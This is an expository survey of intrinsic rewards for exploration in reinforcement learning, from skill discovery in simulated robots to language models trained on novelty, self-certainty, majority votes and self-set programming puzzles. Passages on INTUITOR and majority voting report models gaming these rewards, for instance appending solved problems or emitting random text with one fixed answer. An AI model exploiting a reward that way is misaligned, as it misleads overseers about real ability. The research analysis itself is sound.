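Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true number in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that number. With eight equally likely numbers and base-2 logarithms, the reward is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and assigns the true number a probability of 1/8. The reward is 2 bits at a probability of 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 3 bits at a probability of 1.

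Each network's learning reinforces the other's. Suppose a simulated robot happens to drift slightly left whenever it receives the number 3. The discriminator learns to associate the left side with 3, so the robot earns more reward for moving further left when it receives 3, and it gradually learns to do so. Eysenbach and colleagues call each number, together with the behaviour it triggers, a skill.

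The constant term −log p(z) gives the agent a reason to keep each episode going. Without it, the reward would be the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible.

This reward is part of a larger objective:

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H is entropy again, and Z, S and A stand for skill, state and action. The first two terms make up the mutual information between skill and state, which is the number of bits one learns about the skill by seeing the state. DIAYN keeps H(Z) at its maximum by drawing every skill equally often. An earlier method learned how often to draw each skill and soon used only a handful, because it drew the more distinct skills more often and so gave them more practice. The last term rewards acting as randomly as possible within each skill. When a robot acts randomly, its skill can be recognised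 from the state only if the other skills lead to different states, so the randomness should make the skills spread further apart.

In simulation, without any task reward, a two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curved path, though never in a straight line. On Mountain Car, the agent found several ways out of the valley.

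The skills also helped with later tasks. When the researchers took the skill that scored best on a task and trained it further with the real reward, it learned faster than a network trained from scratch. The comparison doesn't count the pre-training steps, on the assumption that they are free or shared among many tasks. In another test, a controller that chose a new skill every 100 steps guided the ant to five waypoints in a set order, while ordinary learners did poorly. It did even better when the researchers gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, which built in the knowledge that position matters.

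### When a bent knee counts as a skill

The system needed that hint because mutual information measures whether skills differ, but not by how much. A robot could stand still and bend one knee to one of eight angles, depending on the number it receives. The discriminator can identify the number from the angle every time, so each skill scores the full 3 bits. Eight skills that walked 100 metres in eight directions would score the same, so a robot that has learned the knee bends gets no extra reward for learning to walk.

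Eysenbach and colleagues saw that skills can be told apart by slight differences in state, and relied on randomness to keep skills from being that similar. This works only if the random movements are large enough to blur neighbouring postures together. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that the objective itself is at fault. Mutual information stays the same if every distance between states grows a thousandfold, so methods that maximise it often settle on simple, static behaviours.

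METRA rewards distance instead. A network φ places every state at a point on a map with only a few dimensions, and a skill z is now a direction on that map. At each step the agent earns the distance it has moved in the chosen direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The system could exploit the training objective by stretching the map, so training keeps states that are one step apart in the environment at most 1 apart on the map. The distance on the map between any two states therefore never exceeds the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other, which Park and colleagues call temporal distance.

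Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the distance between the first and last points, measured in the direction z, so rocking back and forth earns nothing. If the robot can bend its knee fully in five steps, the two extreme postures are at most 5 apart. A robot that walks steadily for 100 steps can end up 100 away. Because so few dimensions are available, training assigns them to the longest journeys the robot can find. Measuring distance in steps also works for camera images, where the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to how far a robot has gone.

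In principle, the limit should also weaken the noisy-TV problem. Any frame of static can follow any other, so all the frames must be close together on the map, and an agent watching them covers little distance there. Park and colleagues did not test this.

Experiments in five simulated environments compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. In three of the environments, the agent saw only a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from images. Its skills were the best or nearly the best basis for learning five later tasks. The map also allowed METRA to reach a goal without further training, by choosing the direction from the current state to the goal. METRA beat the competing methods on all five tests of this ability.

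Methods that seek novelty or surprise mostly produced chaotic movements. A robot with many joints can take a practically unlimited number of poses, so a novelty-seeking agent can keep finding new ones while staying in place.

For the walking robots, however, Park and colleagues measured success by the ground covered, which a distance-based objective naturally favours. They also coloured the floor so that the camera image would reveal the robot's position, and chose a different number and type of skills for most of the robots. Travelling far is of little use for precise tasks such as threading a needle. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to manipulate objects, the exploration methods also did reasonably well.

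### Empowerment

Eysenbach and colleagues note that DIAYN can be interpreted as maximising empowerment, if the agent's "actions" are whole skills. For an agent that looks n steps ahead, empowerment, or influence over the environment, is

E(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

where I is mutual information, Sₙ is the observation after n steps, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a world without randomness, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

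For example, an agent that can move in four directions on a grid and looks two steps ahead has 16 possible action sequences. In the middle of a large room, these lead to nine different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. At the closed end of a corridor one cell wide, it can reach only three cells, including its own, so its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment will leave the corridor for the room.

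Once the agent is in the room, it has no reason to leave, because the middle of the room gives it a reward of 3.2 bits on every visit. A curiosity reward would fade as the agent learned. A reliable switch with many settings also traps the agent, but a noisy television doesn't, because the agent has almost no influence over the random pictures.

This makes empowerment a poor guide for gathering varied data, though it may help keep an agent safe, since a broken or trapped robot has little influence over its surroundings. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) examined agents driven by information-seeking and by control in small grid worlds, some with random events and fatal hazards. How well each strategy worked depended on the environment and on how much the agent's world model had learned, and the paper suggests that balancing the two could lead to safe exploration.

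### Exploration as a way to build a dataset

To build a good world model, an agent should explore states where the model can still improve. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) estimates which states these are by training several prediction networks from different starting weights, and it rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (2026), an account of a research seminar, describes disagreement as a way to estimate information gain with little computation.

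Suppose five networks predict whether an unfamiliar switch will turn on a light, and their forecasts are 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The variance of these forecasts is 0.092, so the agent earns a reward for trying the switch. After a few presses, all five forecasts are close to 1 and the reward disappears. The reward also disappears for a fair coin, because all five forecasts end up close to 0.5 even though each toss remains unpredictable. The method depends on the networks being wrong in different ways. If they share a mistake, their forecasts agree and the agent earns no reward for investigating.

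Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy inside the world model, on imagined sequences of actions, so the agent can head for places where it predicts the networks will disagree. A reward for prediction error, by contrast, arrives only after a prediction has failed, so it mainly sends the agent back to places where its predictions were wrong. When someone later supplies a reward for a task, the system can train a policy for that task in the same world model, with little or no new experience.

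The approach struggles when there is too much to learn. In the tests by Park and colleagues, Plan2Explore failed to cover the space of the simulated ant or humanoid. LEXA, a system that uses Plan2Explore to gather data for a goal-reaching policy, made some progress on three of five tasks but had trouble with the same two robots.

A log of experience can also be useful without a world model. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats et al., 2022) introduced a procedure called ExORL, in which an exploring agent first records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, with no task reward. Later, someone writes a reward function for a task and uses it to label each transition with the reward it would have received. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the labeled data without acting in the environment again. The same log of a simulated walker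 can be labeled once with rewards for standing upright and again with rewards for running.

Training on a fixed log often fails because the algorithm overestimates the value of actions that aren't in the log and never gets to try them. Specialised algorithms deal with this by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms could match or beat the specialised ones when the log came from diverse exploration, presumably because a varied log includes many of the bad actions and their consequences. However, ExORL can't help with anything the explorer never came across, and it works only if a program can calculate the reward from the logged data.

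### Which signal prepares an agent best?

The Unsupervised RL Benchmark, released in 2021, gave researchers a common test. Each agent trains for 2 million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one, across 12 simulated tasks. AIhub's *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (2022), a post by members of the benchmark's team, adds a third family to the knowledge-based and competence-based methods. This family, called data-based, seeks varied observations. The team was surprised that the competence-based methods, which include DIAYN, did significantly worse than the others. The post presents Contrastive Intrinsic Control as the first competence-based method to reach leading results.

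Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that novelty-seeking methods did badly and that Contrastive Intrinsic Control left large areas unexplored. The results may disagree partly because the tests measure different things. The benchmark lets each agent continue learning with a reward, so it measures how quickly the pre-trained network learns. An agent that has moved erratically for a long time may have learned a lot about controlling its body without having gone anywhere. METRA's tests instead measured how much ground the agent covered, or kept the learned skills fixed and built on them.

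Pre-training also takes many steps. Even if four tasks share one run of 2 million steps, each task's share is 500,000, five times the number of steps it trains for with a reward. This may not matter in a simulator, but on a real robot every step takes time and wears the machine.

### Robots that play

Several groups have recently applied these methods to real four-legged robots. The method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) discovered various ways of moving directly on a Unitree A1 robot. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports an 18.3 percent increase in state coverage and the transfer of skills from simulation to a physical robot. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) reports that an A1 leapt a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 centimetres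 high. But that system combined skill discovery with a reward for the task, so the results show that varied skills help an agent explore, but not how much the robot would have learned without the task.

Work on robot arms and hands has moved further from intrinsic rewards. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm played by itself for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. A vision-language model proposes an instruction based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a second model tries to carry it out. Rewording the instruction produces different, often clumsy behavior, which adds useful variety. The instructions take the place of a curiosity reward and draw on what the models learned earlier from human data.

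Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of this play and used it to train a world model that predicts video of the results of the arm's actions. They compared it with models trained on data from people operating the arm, either to perform tasks or just to play with the objects. When each model had six hours of data, the one trained on robot play predicted missed grasps, slips and collisions more accurately than either model trained on human data. The models trained on human data often predicted success where the real robot had failed, because people seldom fail at the tasks they demonstrate.

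The more accurate predictions were also useful for testing and training robot policies. Across 18 policies, success rates inside the world model had a correlation of 0.88 with success rates in reality. Training a policy inside the world model raised its success rate on the real robot by up to 65 percent.

The model trained on the varied human play data predicted failed actions better than the one trained on human demonstrations, by a standard measure of visual similarity, but it was the worst at estimating how well policies would do. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety may hurt when it doesn't match the behaviour of the policies under test. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, also warns that autonomous play may lack the structure of real tasks, and recommends combining it with purposeful behaviour.

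He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, started with about 15 minutes of a person using a robot hand to play with a cube, with no set goal. A network learned to imitate this play and then continued playing by itself, generating experience to train a world model. To turn the cube to a requested orientation, the system draws 1,024 short action sequences from the play network, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and begins carrying out the best one. In simulation, it came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target in 72.7 percent of trials. A conventional learner with a reward for the task needed about 490 times as much experience to reach comparable performance, but was more precise after that much training.

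A program labelled each stretch of the same log with the orientation it happened to reach, and a policy trained to imitate the labelled data succeeded in only 25.8 percent of trials. The log contained useful movements, but imitation combined them poorly. This shows that the value of a log depends heavily on how a system uses it, though it was not a test of ExORL, which uses reinforcement learning on its relabelled data.

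He and colleagues also compared two versions of the play network, one that always produced the same action in a given situation and one that sampled from many. The cube reached 87.6 percent of the possible orientations with the first and 98.8 percent with the second. The gap was larger for transitions, the different ways of moving between orientations, with coverage of 55.4 percent for the first and 84.2 percent for the second. A world model has to predict what each action will do, so it needs training data with many actions from the same state, and counting only the orientations reached misses most of the difference between the two versions.

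More play also improved the world model on a real hand, but slowly. As the data grew from about half an hour to five hours, the average error in predicting the cube's rotation fell from 35.0 to 28.4 degrees. Assuming the cube stayed still gave an error of 38.6 degrees. He and colleagues argue that curiosity is a poor fit for manipulation because seeking novelty doesn't teach a hand to keep hold of an object. They have not yet reported an experiment comparing curiosity with play.

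### Five times more states

In November 2026, Induction Labs reported applying self-directed exploration to a computer terminal, where an agent types commands and reads the text that comes back. The company's "intrinsic discovery" method reached up to five times more diverse states than a fixed policy, according to *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, a favourable IBTimes UK profile of the company's co-founder. The company then used only this experience, with no human-supervised data at that stage, to train a world model that predicts how a terminal will respond. It says the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2.

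The fivefold figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't explain how the company decides that two states are different. If any difference counts, an agent could keep reaching new states by printing random numbers or creating empty folders with different names, without learning anything about computers. A stricter count might group states by what the command did, such as changing a file's permissions or causing a particular error. Fivefold is also only the best result, and the comparison is with a policy that never changes, which is easy to beat.

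The benchmark result is better evidence of usefulness because it tests predictions. The test's name suggests that it is related to AgentWorldBench, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced to check whether predicted responses match those of real environments in form, facts and consistency. About 350 of AgentWorldBench's 2,170 examples come from terminals. But IBTimes UK gives no scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, while Induction Labs trained its own specifically to predict terminals. A specialised model could win even if its exploration method added nothing. To isolate the effect of exploration, the company would have to compare its world model with two copies trained on the same amount of experience, one using data from the fixed policy and the other using data from people at work.

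## Language models rewarded for novelty or for their own confidence

A language model working on a maths problem gets no outside response until its answer is complete, unlike an agent exploring a computer terminal, which receives text it didn't write after every command. Researchers have therefore built intrinsic rewards from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, or from the agreement between its separate attempts. Some of these rewards favour answers to which the model assigns a low probability, and others favour high-probability answers.

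### Why novelty is hard to measure in text

The usual curiosity signal in video games is the error in predicting the next observation. This signal is useless for language models. As Yang and colleagues point out, the next state in text generation is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so a forward model would predict it perfectly and the reward would always be zero. Counting visits has the same problem as with game screens, because nearly every answer would count as new, even one that only reworded an old argument.

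A useful count has to group texts by their ideas. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CDE* by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They sorted the embeddings into cells and counted the number in each. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

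Measuring novelty by the model's own probabilities takes less compute, but this measure is easy to exploit. A string of unrelated words is less probable than almost any original proof, so a model rewarded only for improbable text would earn the most reward by writing nonsense. This is the noisy-TV problem again, except that a language model can generate the noise itself instead of having to find it in its environment.

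### A bonus for unlikely answers

CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, limits this risk by keeping a verifier's judgement of the answer as the main reward. Its first bonus is

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each token oₜ when it wrote it. B is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B would be 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69.

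The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 2 and the other constants set to 1. The more predictable answer then scores 1.11 if it is right and −0.89 if it is wrong. The less predictable one hits the cap and scores 1.5 or −0.5. Nonsense that ends in a wrong answer therefore never beats a right answer, however improbable it is. Among right answers, training favours the unfamiliar ones, and among wrong answers it penalises confident mistakes most.

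The second bonus is for training algorithms that use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the model by the standard deviation of their estimates, after scaling and capping it. Plan2Explore also rewarded disagreement between prediction networks. Disagreement among the critic's estimates fell steadily during training and was higher on questions from outside the training set, as one would expect of a measure of novelty.

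The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and about 17,000 maths problems with known answers. The table compares ordinary GRPO training with the same training plus the perplexity bonus. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Test | Right on a single attempt: no bonus | With bonus | Right at least once in 16: no bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 87.3% | 87.7% | not given | not given |
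| AMC 2023 | 63.6% | 67.8% | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 23.5% | 39.2% | 42.5% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points, from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. The last two columns better indicate whether the model can solve a wider range of problems. They show a gain on AIME, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the 6.6-point gain on the 2024 test is about two more problems solved. AMC showed no real gain, and another table in the same paper, apparently for the same runs, shows the AMC figure falling from 91.1 to 89.2 percent.

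The critic's bonus raised average single-attempt accuracy from 46.5 to 48.6 percent with 16 outputs, but its effect on the range of problems the model could solve was erratic. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts was 36.0 percent without the bonus, 35.5 with four outputs, 46.4 with eight and 41.9 with 16. CDE may therefore have widened the range, but the evidence is thin. A model can fail a problem 16 times and still solve it on the hundredth attempt, so these tests can't show that training enabled the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

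The bonus helped only when it was temporary. When its weight stayed constant, the average was 48.2 percent, the same as without the bonus. Dai and colleagues got the best result by keeping it strong early on and then removing it abruptly.

They also found that in ordinary training, the model at first gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, but this gap disappeared as training went on. With the perplexity bonus, the gap remained. Any method that treats confidence as a sign of correctness may therefore become less reliable over the course of ordinary training.

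### The same formula with the sign reversed

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dispensed with the verifier altogether. Their method, INTUITOR, rewards a language model only for its certainty about its own output. At each token, the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. INTUITOR measures how far this distribution is from uniform, where every token would be equally likely, and averages the result over the answer:

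C = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's distribution at token t, U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens and natural logarithms, a uniform prediction scores 0. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.05, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.08. GRPO then reinforces the attempts with above-average certainty.

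Other certainty rewards use different formulas. One of those listed by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is CDE's perplexity bonus with the sign reversed. The answer with token probabilities of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.11 from CDE, and the one with 0.5 gets 0.69. The certainty reward gives them −0.11 and −0.69, so the first scores higher.

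Novelty and certainty rewards are both intrinsic because the system computes them from its own predictions, but they push training in opposite directions. As the model becomes more familiar with something, the novelty reward shrinks and the certainty reward grows, so a model trained on certainty gets more reward by becoming surer of what it already does. Both can improve test scores because CDE uses novelty as a small, temporary supplement to a verifier, while certainty can bring out abilities that the model already has but uses unreliably.

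Zhao and colleagues used a method called INTUITOR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems without showing it any answers. Its score on MATH500, a standard maths test, rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for the same training with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test unrelated to the training problems, INTUITOR raised the score from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while training with correct answers lowered it to 8.5 percent.

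Training raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on a test of school-level math word problems. This gain probably reflects little new mathematical knowledge, because the original model tended to produce repetitive nonsense when a question came in chat format, and training fixed that. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that Zhao and colleagues ran in the benchmark's own format, the model improved only from 29.7 to 31.0 percent.

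The certainty score can also be exploited. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the model being trained learned, at around the hundredth update, to follow its answer with another problem that was already solved. This raised its average certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the current version of the model did the scoring, and concluded that using the current version prevents it. Longer experiments by other groups have not supported that conclusion.

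### Rewarding the most common answer

Self-consistency rewards depend on agreement between whole answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model attempt each problem 32 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. If 14 attempts end in 12, ten end in 15 and the rest are scattered, each of the 14 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, even if the right answer is 15.

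At first, this roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on competition problems that were not in its training set. On two of three training sets, the method's best result matched that of training with correct answers.

He and colleagues explain the early success as sharpening, meaning that the model becomes more consistent in preferences it already had. They assume a standard training objective with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If p is the probability of the most common answer, the best the model can do against that objective is to change p to p′, where

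p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

If the factor e^(1/β) is 2, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 percent over four rounds. An actual training step moves the probability in the same direction, but less far. The equation doesn't include correctness, so the model becomes more reliable when the most common answer is right, but gradually loses the right answer when the most common one is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that under this reward the likeliest answer approaches a probability of 1, whether or not it is true.

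He and colleagues checked this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and on the other three its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

### How voting can teach something new

An appendix by He and colleagues reports that a model trained on its own votes did better than those votes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 percent on AIME 2024 when it took the most common answer from 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training on votes for the same 30 problems, it got 68.1 percent right on a single attempt. The result covers one small exam, but it contradicts the theory that training only sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately, which predicts that the model could never beat its votes.

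Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong vote does little harm unless the other wrong votes push the network in the same direction. This is because each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems, 256 in their main experiment, and applies the total to a single network. They estimate that a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in its answers.

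This happens because adjustments in unrelated directions partly cancel when added together. A hundred of them add up to only about ten times the size of one, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way. The adjustments from right answers tend to share a direction because right answers use the same skills, whereas those from wrong votes turned out to be about as unrelated to one another as those from random rewards.

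In the first batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Wilson and colleagues also reversed up to 30 percent of the correct labels at random, and the direction of the update did not change. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined the direction of the update.

Voting can therefore transfer skills from problems the model usually gets right to those it usually gets wrong. However, training by voting closely matches labelled training only at each update, not over a whole run. When Wilson and colleagues took the most common answer on new problems, training on correct answers still gave better results. Voting mainly made single attempts more reliable. Their explanation also implies that voting will fail wherever a model makes the same mistake on many problems.

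### When the training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues saw such a failure on their hardest training set, DAPO. Accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training with labels eventually achieved, then fell sharply as the training reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes a reward based on agreement, because all of the model's attempts at a question give the same answer.

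The timing of the collapse varies widely between models and rewards. The step counts below come from different set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Reward | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | Collapsed by step 40 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority vote | Collapsed by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | Declined after 400–600 steps | Shafayat and colleagues |
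| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | Majority vote | Collapsed at about step 1,000 | He and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Majority vote | Stayed stable throughout the run | He and colleagues |

He and colleagues also compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Majority voting and INTUITOR's self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. Rewarding an answer's joint probability made answers too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have less than 0.00003. Rewards that average over tokens avoid this problem but encourage repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

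*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that prolonged training on votes failed for every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. Prolonged training on self-certainty failed for all of them, with the mathematics model collapsing after about 200 steps. INTUITOR's early results are therefore weak evidence of how longer runs would turn out.

Some obvious remedies make collapse happen sooner. In tests by He and colleagues, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 votes per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More votes identify the most common answer more reliably, but they also make training push the model harder towards that answer. Larger models also collapsed sooner than smaller ones of the same family.

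Several other remedies work, but they limit how much a model can learn from voting. Shafayat et al. could stop training at peak accuracy by checking the model on a small set of problems with known answers. They also kept training stable by collecting all the votes from the original model in advance, or by using only the easiest third of the problems. He et al. avoided collapse over 600 steps by training on no more than 128 problems, whereas runs with 512 or more consistently failed. Voting is therefore useful for adapting a model to a particular exam, but these limits are a serious weakness in a method meant to supply endless training data.

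Training on small sets was safe even when nearly all the votes were wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was usually incorrect, and training on them still improved its scores on AIME and AMC. Correct answers can't explain this gain, but early training may mostly teach a model to present its answers in the right format, a possibility they cite from earlier work.

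They suggest using the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from later training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under voting gained more. Measuring the collapse took less than a fifth of the computation of full training and needed no answer key. For lasting improvement, they favour rewards that rely on something easier to check than to produce. In an arithmetic puzzle, a model that checked whether its own expression hit the target number learned much more than one rewarded for confidence. The accuracy of its checks dropped around step 200 but then recovered.

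### Training with no reward at all

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists found that rats allowed to wander a maze without food later learned the route to food unusually quickly. Edward Tolman called this latent learning. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models by adding an unrewarded phase before ordinary training with a verifier.

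In the unrewarded phase, the model attempts maths problems and training reinforces every attempt equally, right or wrong. Novelty earns no bonus, so the model is not exploring in the sense of seeking out the unfamiliar. Unlike the rats, which saw new walls and corridors in the maze, the model sees only the questions and its own words.

Xiong and colleagues tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks. The unrewarded phase alone raised average scores by 2.4 to 12.9 points. After both phases, the models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models trained with rewards throughout. The largest of these gains, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, came mostly from solving five more problems on two small exams. Each phase lasted 500 steps, so the two-phase models also seem to have had twice as much training as the others.

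It is unclear why the unrewarded phase helps. Xiong and colleagues prove that it cannot reduce performance if the model's earlier changes have already favoured more useful tokens. But at the start the model has not yet changed, and their formula then predicts no change.

The training objective suggests another explanation. If training reinforced every attempt equally, the effects would cancel out on average, because the model can't make all its answers more likely at once. However, the objective divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a 100-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 10-token answer. On average this favours shorter answers, which would help a model that rambles and never states a result. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school-level word problems rose from 23.0 to 64.4 percent in the unrewarded phase, which looks more like the model learning to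 finish its answers than learning new mathematics. Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by repeating the phase without dividing by length.

They also trained two models to operate phone and computer screens, with less even results. On a test of multi-step phone tasks, the smaller model chose the right type of action 38.3 percent of the time before training and 67.3 percent after the unrewarded phase. The larger model improved only from 55.7 to 57.7 percent, and on several other screen tests the unrewarded phase made it slightly worse.

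## A language model that sets its own programming problems

Language models that learn from their own confidence or votes still practise on problems that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes those problems too. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a language model that invents programming puzzles and trains on solving them. This is self-play, because the same network proposes and solves the puzzles. The verifier is Python, which runs each program to find the right answer, so the model can't get a higher reward just by agreeing with itself.

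### Three puzzles from one program

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program adds up the odd numbers in a list, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 4. In a deduction puzzle, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction puzzle, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Either [1, 2, 3] or [1, 3] is correct, since Python checks the answer by running the program on it. In an induction puzzle, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short hint, and writes the program. Python also tests that program on examples the solver hasn't seen, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails.

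For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives six earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different, then produces a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs for it. A filter runs each program twice and discards it if it crashes, returns nothing or gives different outputs. The filter also rejects programs that use certain modules, including those for random numbers and dates. The output of the run becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't have to solve its own puzzle. Every valid puzzle joins the collection that supplies examples for later rounds.

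The same network then tries to solve the puzzles. It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. Each training step adjusts the network for both setting and solving puzzles, and a full run lasts 500 steps.

### What the proposer earns

To score a puzzle, the system has the solver attempt it eight times. If s is the share of right answers, the proposer's reward is

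r = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1
r = 1 − s, otherwise

The proposer receives a learnability reward, which depends on how many of the solver's eight attempts are right. The reward is 0 if none are right, 0.875 if one is, 0.5 if four are and 0 if all eight are. It is highest for puzzles that the solver can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

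Their description is closer to the truth if one allows for chance. A puzzle that the solver hardly ever gets right will usually show no successes in eight attempts, and so earn nothing. If p is the solver's true chance of success, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average of 1 − s, and the second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The result is 0.07 when p is 1 percent and 0.50 when p is 50 percent. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26 percent, so a proposer that maximises its reward should aim for puzzles the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts instead of eight, this target would fall to about 6 percent.

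### Self-made puzzles against human problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and its programming variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. They tested both on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, all human-written. The Coder model averaged 50.4 percent across the two subjects, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of this size trained on human-curated problems. In mathematics, the general model gained 10.9 points to reach 38.4 percent, and the Coder model gained 15.2 to reach 39.1 percent, although neither had practised any mathematics during this training. Models that other groups had trained on human coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

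The 1.8-point lead doesn't show that self-made puzzles are better than human problems. The runner-up, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 percent after training on 57,000 human-curated problems, but it started from the general model. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 percent when it started from the same model. Averaging the two subjects also favors a system that improves at both, and most rivals had trained on only one. In mathematics alone, three of the four models trained on human mathematics problems beat both Absolute Zero models. Absolute Zero also trained for more steps than such models usually do.

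The puzzles came close to matching problems collected by people, without the work of collecting them. The general model scored 46.8 percent, about the same as the 46.7 percent scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that the model's developer had trained for general use on about a million examples.

Larger models gained more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models started at nearly the same score, 40.2 and 40.1 percent, so a lower starting score doesn't explain the larger model's bigger gain. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model, gained 3.2 points from training on its own problems, compared with 4.5 from training on human problems. Its run on its own problems also produced the alarming passage that Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

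### Which parts of the proposer matter

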